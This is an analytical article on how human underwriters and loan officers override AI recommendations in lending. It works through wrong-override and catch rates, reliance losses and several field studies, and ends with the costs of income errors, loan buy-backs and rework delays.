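The last column may be more realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one type of data, participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice when it came without explanations. The catch rate would be below 40.0% if some of those overrides replaced one wrong answer with another.

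If u and c stay the same, most of the benefit of a better AI is lost in review. Suppose the lender in the example replaces its AI with one that is 99% accurate, and the underwriters still override 10% of its correct decisions and fix 60% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 files, they repair 6 and spoil 99, leaving 897 correct. The lender's accuracy rises by only 1.2 percentage points, although the AI's rose by four.

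A lender can find out whether review raised accuracy by auditing only the overrides, because review doesn't change accepted summaries. In the earlier example of 10,000 summaries, underwriters made 300 catches and 270 wrong overrides, a net gain of 30 correct files, or 0.3 percentage points. The gain is the same whether 2% or 20% of the accepted summaries contained errors. If auditors checked a random half of the 600 overrides, however, the 95% margin of error on the net gain would be about 47 files, which is larger than the gain itself, so they could not be sure that review had helped. The lender still needs to audit accepted files to learn u and c.

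### Reading accuracy and override rates together

The raw override rate is more useful when the lender knows how accurate its AI is. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if reviewers override more than twice the AI's error rate, final accuracy must be lower than the AI's. The limit is 10% of summaries for an AI that is 95% accurate and 2% for one that is 99% accurate. The underwriters who overrode 95 correct summaries and fixed 30 wrong ones made 125 overrides, or 12.5%. Even if they had fixed all 50 wrong summaries, their other 75 overrides would have made correct ones wrong, and accuracy would have been 92.5%, below the AI's 95%. An override rate under the limit doesn't guarantee that reviewers will match the AI's accuracy. In the trial where underwriters answered first, they overrode only 6% of summaries and were still less accurate than the AI.

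Reviewers who cannot tell right summaries from wrong ones will override both at the same rate, so u equals c. Schoeffer and colleagues show that overriding at random can never be expected to raise accuracy above the AI's own if the AI is right more than half the time. If underwriters overrode a random 5% of the summaries from an AI that is 95% accurate, they would make about 47 or 48 correct summaries per thousand wrong and fix two or three wrong ones, assuming every override of a wrong summary corrected it.

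Final accuracy alone can also hide what reviewers are doing. In a hypothetical example from the paper, the AI is 70% accurate, and reviewers who cannot tell good advice from bad reach 50%. Two changes to the AI's explanations each raise that to 60%. With the first, reviewers accept only 30% of the AI's answers, correcting all its mistakes but also overriding 57% of its correct answers. With the second, they accept 90%, overriding 14% of the correct answers and correcting no mistakes. Reporting only the 60% would make the two changes look equally good, although they call for opposite remedies.

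Readers of published studies can often recover the missing numbers. If a study reports the AI's accuracy, the final accuracy and the override rate, the equations in the paper reduce to:

wrong overrides = (AI accuracy − final accuracy + override rate) / 2

These are all shares of all decisions. For the 1,000-summary example, (95 − 88.5 + 12.5)/2 gives 9.5%, or 95 wrong overrides. Dividing 9.5% by the AI's accuracy of 95% gives a u of 10%.

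### What the formulas assume

Schoeffer and colleagues consider decisions with two possible answers, such as whether to approve a loan, where overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. An income figure can be wrong in many ways, so the formula for calculating the number of wrong overrides is only approximate for income summaries. In the example of 10,000 summaries, it gives 285 wrong overrides instead of 270, because underwriters replaced 30 wrong figures with other wrong figures and the formula counts half of these as wrong overrides and half as catches.

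The limit of twice the error rate can also mislead if underwriters often replace one permitted figure with another, since those overrides leave the summary correct. The break-even avoids both problems because u counts only correct summaries that became wrong, and c counts only wrong ones that became right. But it gives every error equal weight, although loan errors are rarely equally serious, and it leaves out review time.

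A lender's rates with one AI may not predict its results with another. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to over-rely on highly accurate AI and under-rely on less accurate AI. If so, replacing a 95% AI with a 99% one could lower both u and c. The lender couldn't tell from the break-even alone which would fall further, so it would have to measure both again.

Finally, u and c require each output to be either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that text from language models can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. For example, an income summary might give the right monthly figure but cite the wrong pay slip. If an underwriter corrects the citation but replaces the income with a wrong figure, the review contains both a catch and a wrong override.

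The lender can handle this by scoring each fact separately, but the rates will then be very different from the rates per summary. Suppose each of 1,000 summaries contains ten facts, 9,900 of the 10,000 facts are right, and underwriters wrongly change 36 of those. The wrong-override rate per fact is about 0.4%. If those changes spoil 36 of 950 otherwise correct summaries, the rate per summary is 3.8%. Either measure is reasonable, as long as the lender calculates the AI's accuracy and the catch rate for the same unit.

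### Relying too little, or on the wrong files

Underwriters who make many wrong overrides may be following the AI too rarely, or about often enough but on the wrong files. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also calls that definition common but notes that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well.

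Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition can lead to contradictions. If people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. But when researchers score such experiments case by case, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much.

Their alternative starts with the reliance level, the probability that a reviewer follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. Suppose underwriters and the AI disagree on 100 files, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 files with fixed salaries, and the underwriters are right on 70% of the 40 files with variable pay. For simplicity, assume nothing else in the file indicates who is right.

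| Way of choosing | Times the AI's figure is chosen | Right figures |
|---|---|---|
| Always the underwriter's figure | 0 | 34 |
| Always the AI's figure | 100 | 66 |
| The AI's for salaries, the underwriter's for variable pay | 60 | 82 |
| The AI's for 50 of the salaries, the underwriter's for the rest | 50 | 74 |
| What the underwriters did: the AI's for 40 salaries and 10 with variable pay | 50 | 62 |

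The best possible score is 82, which requires following the AI on 60 files. The underwriters followed it on only 50, so by this definition they under-relied. If they had chosen those 50 as well as possible, they would have scored 74. The 8-file difference is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. They actually scored 62, and the remaining 12-file difference is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI was more likely than they were to be right.

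Guo and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of the most that choosing case by case could add. Always using the AI's figure would get 66 files right, and choosing case by case could add at most 16 more, so the losses of 8 and 12 files become 0.50 and 0.75. In this example, persuading underwriters to accept more summaries would recover at most 8 of the 20 lost files unless they also became better at choosing which to accept. When Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments, they found sources of loss in each that the original papers had not accounted for.

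Under this definition, a wrong override can be a reasonable decision. An underwriter who keeps the hand-calculated figure for every variable-pay file will be wrong on 12 of the 40, but has no better policy available. Those 12 would be a poor reason to criticise the underwriter, but they belong in u because in each one the lender ended up with a wrong figure when the AI's was right.

It is hard to decide what information the underwriter could have used. If the pay slips settled every disagreement, a careful underwriter could have been right on all 100 files. The reliance loss would then be 16 files and the discrimination loss 22, even though the decisions were the same. The method also requires the underwriter's own first answer, so a lender that normally shows the summary from the start would have to collect first answers on a sample of files. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who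 commit to an answer may become anchored to it. If so, the sample would show more under-reliance than there is in ordinary review.

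## Judging overrides by how loans turned out

Much of the field research on people who overrule lending software judges overrides by whether the borrower repaid, which lenders record anyway. Unlike a recalculated income figure, repayment is known only for loans the lender made, so nobody learns whether a refusal was a mistake. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision they want to judge also determines which cases get an outcome, or label.

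Suppose an AI recommends approving 800 of 1,000 loan applications and refusing the other 200, and underwriters make the final decisions.

| AI's recommendation | Underwriter's decision | Applications | What the lender later learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 700 | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve | 60 | Whether the borrower repaid |
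| Refuse | Refuse | 140 | Nothing |

If 21 of the 700 borrowers default (3%) and 6 of the 60 do (10%), the lender can see that lending against the AI's advice was riskier than lending with it. The lender would most want to look for under-reliance among the 100 applicants whom the underwriters refused and the AI would have approved, but it has no repayment records to show whether those refusals were right. If 3% of these applicants would have defaulted, the underwriters turned away 97 people who would have repaid, but if 30% would have defaulted, the refusals probably saved the lender money.

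The lender also cannot safely fill the gap with the results of approved borrowers who had similar incomes and credit scores. The underwriters treated the refused applicants differently for some reason, which may not appear in the data. An applicant might have mentioned that they expected to be made redundant, or the underwriter might have misread a form.

Even after a loan has ended, its outcome cannot show whether the lending decision was right, because a borrower with a 30% chance of default will still repay seven times out of ten. Researchers therefore compare groups of loans, but they can rarely calculate a wrong-override rate from the results, because that requires knowing the right decision on every application.

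### Loans bought despite a warning

One solution is to find loans that went ahead despite a poor rating. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored buyer of home loans like Fannie Mae, bought nearly 1,000 from a major lender as part of an affordable-housing programme. Underwriters had rated some by hand as "accept" and others as "caution". In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) ran the same loans through two versions of Freddie Mac's software, Loan Prospector, and compared the ratings with how many borrowers later fell 90 days behind. In the table, a delinquency figure of 1 is the average for all the loans.

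| Underwriters | Model | Share of loans, 1995 model | Delinquency, 1995 model | Share of loans, 2000 model | Delinquency, 2000 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Among loans the 1995 model accepted, those the underwriters had marked "caution" went delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate, the same as those they had accepted. Loans that the underwriters accepted but the model marked "caution" went delinquent at 1.75 times the average rate. If the underwriters could have refused every loan they marked "caution", they would have turned down 46% of the loans the 1995 model accepted, very few of which went delinquent.

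The 2000 model accepted 87% of the loans, including most of those that had worried the underwriters. It probably had an advantage, because Freddie Mac released it years after lenders made these loans and could draw on much more experience of how borrowers behaved.

The underwriters had rated the loans without seeing the model's answer, so these were disagreements rather than overrides. Some underwriters might have reconsidered if they had known the model disagreed. The sample also leaves out anyone the original lender refused, so it reduces the selective-labels problem but doesn't remove it. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in showing that its software was better than manual underwriting.

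Mortgage lenders now see the software's recommendation and can still refuse a loan that it would approve. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined confidential US data on applications, including the recommendations of automated systems. They found that lenders often impose overlays, which are standards stricter than the software's. A lender may do this because it fears having to buy back a bad loan or face a lawsuit, even if a government programme nominally guarantees the loan.

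To study these extra refusals, Bhutta and colleagues measured how readily each lender refused white applicants with similar recorded risks. Loans from stricter lenders tended to perform better than the recorded risks would predict, which suggests that those lenders were responding to real risks missing from the data, such as a lack of savings. The finding does not show that the extra refusals were worthwhile, because a lender can reduce its default rate by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid. The researchers add that stricter standards may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

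They mainly asked whether lenders depart from the software's advice in a discriminatory way. After accounting for the recommendations and other recorded risks, they found that lenders refused Black applicants about two percentage points more often than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about one point more often. Differences in unrecorded risk seemed to explain at least part of these gaps. Lenders often attributed the additional refusals to verification problems or incomplete applications, so how they handle documents can affect who gets a loan.

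### Letting chance choose the underwriter

A lender that assigns applications at random doesn't have to guess what refused applicants would have done. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US car lender that did this. According to their 2021 slides, the lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and gave each application an equal chance of going to the machine or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced 140,000 loans. Because the machine and the human underwriters received similar applicants, any systematic difference in results should come from how they chose borrowers and set terms.

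The human underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. The humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex.

The machine was fairly simple. It applied an equation from a statistical regression, as Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix. The human underwriters instead used guidelines that sorted borrowers into broad risk tiers. All borrowers in a tier received the same interest rate, so an underwriter following the guidelines had less room to price small differences in risk.

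Pay may also have contributed to the gap. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, noted that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. They bid against other lenders, and their employer required a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win the contract therefore had a reason to keep risky borrowers' loans just below 125%, where they could offer a lower rate. Among loans just below that limit, the machine's default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters', and its profits were 7.5 points higher.

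Indarte also suggested that complex loans might be easier to manipulate. If so, the human underwriters' poor results on them would be further evidence of bad incentives rather than limited ability.

About 85% of the loans were due to run beyond the end of the data, so the researchers had to estimate their remaining payments. The loans that had reached the end of their terms showed a similar advantage of 2.5 points, so the estimates probably did not create the result. Confirming that the two groups of applicants were alike is harder because, as Indarte pointed out, the ideal check would include applicants the lender refused. The averages also cover only loans the lender made, so they leave out any profit lost by refusing good borrowers.

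More importantly for under-reliance, the underwriters and the machine worked separately. The experiment therefore shows what a lender might lose by using human underwriters instead of this machine, but not what those underwriters would have done if they had seen the machine's answer.

### Giving people more room to disagree

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied people who did see the model's recommendation first. They worked with Credit2B, a company that helps suppliers decide how much credit to give business customers who pay after delivery. Its model recommended a credit limit for each customer. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers also had a slider to raise or lower the limit. Credit2B told them to use it if they had private information about the customer.

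Most of these decisions changed the amount of credit instead of refusing it, so the researchers could usually see whether the customer paid on time. The suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations than the others. They made many small reductions and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more overall.

Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. The improvement in credit risk was limited to private companies with neither public financial statements nor social-media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media. The suppliers apparently had useful knowledge to add mainly about customers with the least public information.

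Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led them to accept worse credit risks, but their sales orders also grew more. The model was trained only to predict late payment, and a supplier might reasonably accept a higher risk of late payment to win a large order. An override can therefore be right for the business even if it looks wrong as a prediction of late payment.

The result is less clear-cut than a comparison of a model with and without human overrides, because suppliers without the slider could already depart from the recommendation to some extent. Across all suppliers, lending differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. Credit2B did not save the slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the amounts lent. One of their measures of success was the customer's later score from Credit2B's own model, which is not an independent test of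 whether that model was wrong. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied what loan evaluators knew when they decided whether to disagree with an algorithm. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and some could also see the reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. Overall, the joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

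The benefit depended on when the evaluators disagreed with the algorithm. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the reasons made overrides more selective but did not substantially increase their number. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it seems to have reduced the discrimination loss without much change in the reliance level.

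The most useful warning sign was inconsistent reasoning by the algorithm, which the researchers call self-contradiction. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to refuse a borrower because of a long record of on-time repayment and low existing debts. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm in such cases, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision. According to Lu, the collaboration reduced refusals of good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

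In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. An explanation is presumably easier to check when the evaluator has facts to compare it with.

### Comparing an officer's terms with the AI's

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of the company's loan officers approved in 2024. For each application, an AI recommended approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer saw the recommendation, met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and then made the final decision.

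Officers often disagreed with the AI. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans they approved. On average, they also approved larger loans, lower interest rates and longer terms than it recommended.

Chen and colleagues estimated that the officers' decisions increased profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent. But the results varied widely, and the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. This figure mostly depends on how much they lent and on what terms, and there is no single correct loan amount, so it is not a wrong-override rate.

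The average is also uncertain. The researchers know what each loan earned, but they have to estimate what it would have earned on the AI's terms.

In the researchers' example, much depends on that estimate. The AI recommended a credit limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000. The researchers assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much.

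| | Amount drawn | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's terms, actual result | ¥100,000 | ¥5,933 |
| AI's terms, as the researchers estimate them | ¥50,000 | ¥3,491 |
| AI's terms, if the borrower had still drawn ¥100,000 | ¥100,000 | ¥6,982 |

Under the researchers' assumption, the officer added ¥2,442 to the lender's profit. But the AI's limit would have covered everything the borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the officer's decision would have cost the lender ¥1,049. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption with evidence that borrowing rises almost in proportion to the credit limit. When they tried an alternative close to the one in the last row, their results on when officers add value became much weaker.

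The estimate is even more uncertain when the AI recommended refusing the loan. The researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that this other borrower would have repaid in the same way as the actual one. So even if the AI correctly identified someone who would default, the calculation still counts a default against its recommendation. The results were broadly similar when the researchers left out the loans that defaulted.

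Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal. The company pursues debts aggressively and may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. Larger loans are therefore likely to look profitable, which favours officers who lend more than the AI recommends. The results might differ for a lender that loses more money when borrowers default.

Selective labels are a problem here too, because Chinese data-protection rules prevent the company from keeping information about refused applicants. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refused loans that the AI had approved. If that is right, the missing applications are mostly ones that both the officer and the AI would have refused. It would also mean that the study contains very few cases of under-reliance in which an officer refused a borrower whom the AI had correctly accepted.

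### What made the officers' decisions better or worse

The study is more informative about differences between loans than about the average. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments and other records to look for conditions in which officers added more or less profit. The table gives some of the differences, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Condition | Difference in the officer's contribution |
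|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents that the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan during a peak hour | −0.23 |

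Information from the meeting appears to have helped officers make better decisions. One officer learned that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete, which would be hard to tell from the debts alone. Personal connections and pressure to approve loans appear to have made decisions worse. The company displayed the officers' progress on a large screen in the meeting room, so they could see when they were falling behind.

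The researchers treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion when officers lent to people who had borrowed elsewhere, or when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed. One officer told them "we have better judgement than the model", but neither measure shows what an officer was thinking. Asking to see a bank statement, for example, could be needless rework or a sensible check. The difference associated with these requests was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the conditions together, so it is weak evidence that the requests reduced profit.

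Under a new pay policy in July 2024, the company began to judge officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their recent loans. It had not previously considered loan quality explicitly. After the change, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and hometown connections reduced it less, but the losses associated with peer pressure and the two supposed signs of algorithm aversion grew. Making officers responsible for bad loans may have encouraged them to trust their own judgement more, even where the AI was better. The company also separated its lending and sales departments around the same time, so the pay policy may not explain all of these changes.

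### Testing people on loans that have already finished

Researchers can also ask people to judge old loans whose outcomes are known. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, did this with 27 bankers at a large German savings bank. Each banker recommended whether a customer should invest in each of ten personal loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform, first on their own and again after seeing the AI's assessment of the risk. Since all the loans had finished, the researchers could score recommendations not to invest as easily as recommendations to invest.

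The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of the 270 cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues concluded that giving bankers the final say did not make the advice worse, contrary to the worry that people would override AI inefficiently.

With only 27 bankers, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The reported significance level implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. The similar accuracy also conceals many wrong overrides. There were only two possible recommendations, so the formula given earlier applies:

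wrong overrides = (3% + 30%) / 2 = 16.5% of decisions

That is about 45 of the 270. The bankers also corrected the AI about 36 times, which nearly made up for the damage. They had many errors to correct because the AI was only 73% accurate in the researchers' wider tests. With a more accurate AI, disagreeing in 30% of cases would have done much more harm.

Some of these disagreements may not have been deliberate. The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so they could accept the rating and still reach a different conclusion about whether the loan was worth the risk. The researchers also paid them for accurate answers. This removed the incentive to approve more loans, which had affected decisions at the car lender and the Chinese company.

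In a second experiment, the bank's customers followed advice more closely when they knew that a banker had helped produce it, and they made more money as a result. Human involvement can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't make the advice more accurate. This matters less in mortgage underwriting, because borrowers don't choose whether to follow the underwriter's calculation.

### When overrides helped

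The model outperformed people most clearly at Freddie Mac and the car lender, where people worked without it. In the experiments where people saw the model's answer and could change it, human involvement usually had a neutral or positive effect on average. These findings are compatible because people who are worse than a model overall can still improve on it if they accept most of its answers and change only those where they have an advantage. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show that seeing the model's answer caused the difference in results.

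Private information, meaning information the model lacks, is the best-supported advantage people have over it. Costello and colleagues found this advantage by randomly giving suppliers more discretion, and Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a very different market. Experience alone was not enough, since the car lender's professional underwriters still did worse than an equation.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that people can also improve on a model by noticing when its reasons conflict. Reviewers need to see and understand those reasons to do this, but they don't need private information.

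Incentives affect whether people use either advantage well. An underwriter paid to win contracts may ignore a warning that they would heed under a different pay scheme. Evidence from the Chinese company suggests that rewarding loan quality can help, but it did not stop officers from overriding the AI in cases where the AI was probably more accurate.

### What carries over to an income summary

Predicting whether someone will repay a loan means forecasting their behaviour over several years, but most of an income summary is a calculation that an auditor can check immediately. A borrower who earns $2,400 every two weeks has a monthly income of $5,200, whether or not they repay the loan.

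A mortgage lender can still count wrong overrides despite selective labels, because an auditor can recalculate a refused applicant's income as easily as an approved one's, provided the lender has kept the file. Relying on repayment records could even mislead the auditor, since an override that wrongly lowered the income would look prudent if the borrower then repaid.

Private information also has a narrower role. A promise of help from the borrower's family may reduce the risk of default, but it doesn't change what the borrower earns. An underwriter who overrides the AI's figure should be able to point to a fact that affects the borrower's income, such as a recent pay cut the employer revealed on a call, or to an error in the AI's reading, arithmetic or use of the rules. A general impression of the borrower's reliability should be considered in the loan decision, not used to change the figure.

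Looking for contradictions is likely to work well on income summaries too, because their figures ought to agree. In the first example file, comparing the pay frequency with the year-to-date earnings would have confirmed the AI's figure. None of these researchers tested such a check on income summaries, so a lender should try it on seeded files before relying on it.

Given the findings on incentives, an auditor should record the direction of each wrong override as well as its size. Underwriters who benefit from approving more loans have a reason to raise the income figure, while those who are blamed for defaults but never for losing good borrowers have a reason to lower it. If nearly all the wrong overrides lower the figure, excessive caution is a more likely explanation than random arithmetic mistakes.

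Lending studies are most directly relevant to the forecasts in a summary, such as whether overtime will continue. Later pay across a large group of borrowers can help show whether the original judgements were reasonable, though one borrower's pay cannot. A lender could check how often overtime continued in all the files where the AI counted it and the underwriter excluded it. This would require later pay records for refused applicants as well as borrowers, which the lender would usually have no way to get.

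## Working out the cost in errors and delay

Wrongly replacing $5,200 with $4,800 can lead to one borrower being denied a loan and make no difference to another, so a lender also needs to know how much harm its wrong overrides do. A wrong override does the same harm as an accepted AI error that leaves the same wrong figure in the file, but it also takes the underwriter's time.

| Result of the review | Borrower | Lender | Loan buyer |
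|---|---|---|---|
| Income too low | Gets a smaller loan or a refusal | Loses some or all of the lending | Loses little |
| Income too high | May get an unaffordable loan | May have to buy the loan back or pay a fee | Bears losses if nobody finds the error |
| Right income after unneeded rework | Waits longer | Pays for the time, and other files wait too | Loses nothing |

### When the income is too low

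At a 45% debt-to-income limit, understating income by $400 a month removes $180 of permitted monthly payments. If the whole reduction falls on the mortgage, and property tax and insurance stay the same, the loan shrinks by:

180 × (1 − (1 + r)^−360) / r

Here r is the monthly interest rate and 360 is the number of payments in 30 years. At an assumed annual rate of 6.5%, the result is about $28,500. At 7.21%, the average rate reported in the Associated Press's *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (2026), the result is about $26,500.

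The borrower loses $28,500 of borrowing power, not $28,500 in cash. The borrower in the two-weekly pay file was not asking for the maximum, so would need to cut monthly payments by only $140, which equals about $22,100 of borrowing at 6.5%. Paying off the credit cards would be enough, if the borrower had the savings. Otherwise the borrower could look for a cheaper home or try another lender.

The lender's loss depends on whether the borrower takes a smaller loan or goes elsewhere. If the lender earns 1% on a $220,000 loan, it loses about $220 when the borrower takes a loan $22,100 smaller, but $2,200 when the borrower goes elsewhere.

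Loan buyers have little reason to look for understated income. Fannie Mae lets lenders be more conservative than its rules require, provided they treat similar loans consistently. Understating income by misreading a pay slip doesn't meet that condition, but it rarely makes a loan ineligible. A lender that learns about its errors only from loan buyers will therefore hear mostly about overstated income.

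### When the income is too high

In the reverse case, where the AI reports $5,200 and the borrower earns $4,800, a reviewer who accepts the summary misses that the ratio is 47.9%. A lender that discovers the lower income before closing can underwrite the loan again, but one that discovers it after selling the loan may have to buy the loan back.

Mistakes of this kind are among the main defects that loan buyers find. Fannie Mae's *Understand Top Defects to Help Strengthen Loan Quality* (2026) ranks the ten most common significant defects in a random sample of loans it acquired in the second half of 2025. Miscalculated rental income ranked third and miscalculated base income seventh.

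The consulting firm Milliman (2026) explains that a defect triggers a buy-back if correcting it takes the loan's debt-to-income ratio over the limit. Neither an $8,000 error in annual income nor a $50 one would trigger a buy-back if the corrected ratio stayed within the limit. Correcting a monthly income from $5,200 to $4,800 takes a loan over Fannie Mae's 50% cap for automated underwriting only if the reported ratio is above about 46.2%. Of the loans made in the first quarter of 2026 and sold to Fannie Mae, 74.3% by value had ratios below 45%, so this error would not have taken them over that cap.

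Buy-backs are also rare. Milliman's model predicts that lenders will eventually buy back 0.168% of that quarter's Fannie Mae loans and 0.252% of Freddie Mac's. The rate must be higher for loans with overstated income, but Milliman does not estimate it separately.

The chance of discovery matters because a buy-back is expensive. If a lender has to buy back the $220,000 loan and resell it at a 10% discount, it loses $22,000. If loan buyers discover 5% of such errors, the expected cost per error is $1,100, half the $2,200 that the lender loses when a wrong override drives a borrower away. If they discover 20%, the expected cost is $4,400. The discount and discovery rates are invented, but a lender can substitute its own.

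Freddie Mac has begun to replace most buy-backs of performing loans, those whose borrowers are keeping up with payments, with a fee-based scheme. It still samples loans for significant defects as usual, according to its *Performing Loan Repurchase Alternative Pilot Overview*. But under the expanded scheme described in *Building Upon Our Progress to Improve Loan Quality*, lenders with a defect rate above 2% pay a fee based on the balance of all the loans they delivered that quarter. One more error may therefore add nothing to a lender's fees if its defect rate is 1%, but a lot if it takes the rate over 2%. Freddie Mac (2026) reported that buy-backs of performing loans fell by 47% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

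None of these calculations includes the harm to a borrower who cannot keep up with the payments. That harm can be much larger than the lender's loss, and it occurs whether or not anyone discovers the error.

### How rework delays other files

Suppose one underwriter receives an average of eight files in a 480-minute day and spends an average of 48 minutes on each. The underwriter is busy for 384 minutes, or 80% of the day. If a fifth of the files then get 30 minutes of unneeded rework, the average time per file rises to 54 minutes and the underwriter is busy for 90% of the day.

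The rework takes only 48 minutes a day in total, but it has a much larger effect on the queue. In the simplest queue model, files arrive at random and handling times vary widely around their average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The average wait before the underwriter starts a file is:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the day the underwriter is busy.

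| | No rework | Rework on a fifth of files |
|---|---|---|
| Average handling time | 48 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Share of the day busy | 80% | 90% |
| Average wait | 192 minutes | 486 minutes |

The wait rises so sharply because the underwriter clears backlogs in spare time, which the rework has halved. All borrowers wait longer on average, including the four-fifths whose files got no rework. If 40% of files got rework, the average handling time would reach 60 minutes per file, the underwriter would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

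A real lender would probably see smaller delays. If every file took exactly 48 minutes, or 78 with rework, the average wait would rise from 96 minutes to 255. Sharing a queue reduces the delay even more. With five underwriters taking files from a common queue of 40 a day, the average wait in the original model rises from about 27 minutes to 82, which is still roughly triple but adds less than an hour.

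The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue at 90% load can take weeks to reach. It also assumes that the underwriter takes files in order of arrival, never works late and never hurries when the backlog grows. Lenders can break all of these assumptions, for example by paying for overtime, which turns some of the delay into a labour cost. The model is most useful for showing that the same 30 minutes of rework causes much more delay in a busy month than in a quiet one.

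Needless document requests make files wait for the borrower, a delay that more underwriters cannot remove. Suppose the underwriter in the 90% example also sends back one file in ten for an extra pay slip, and spends ten minutes on it when it returns. Counting each return as a separate visit, the underwriter now handles 8.8 visits a day averaging 50 minutes each, and the average wait for each visit is 550 minutes. A file that comes back waits twice, for an average total of more than two working days, plus the time the borrower takes to find the pay slip.

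A day's delay may do harm only if it causes a missed deadline, such as a completion date the borrower has agreed with the seller or the last day of a guaranteed interest rate. A lender estimating the cost of delay should therefore count missed deadlines as well as measuring average waiting times.

### What researchers have timed

Underwriting takes up only part of the time needed to get a mortgage. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, compared early users of automated underwriting in the mid-1990s with similar lenders that had not adopted it. The time from application to closing fell by 3.0 days for users of Fannie Mae's system and 3.6 days for users of Freddie Mac's. Refusals came about 6 and 11 days sooner, respectively. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan concluded that the automated work probably accounted for a modest share of the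 time needed to close a loan.

Among the study's loans from 2018 and 2019, those that lenders made without the system's recommendation to approve took about six days longer to close, perhaps because they needed a second round of underwriting. This is the closest thing to a measurement of delay from overrides, but it covers only cases where lenders were more generous than the software, and those loans may have been slow because they were complicated.

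The opposite disagreement, in which the lender refuses an application the system approved, is closer to under-reliance. Refusals took longer when the lender had used an automated system, especially if the system had first approved the application. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, while others may have followed a problem found late in the process.

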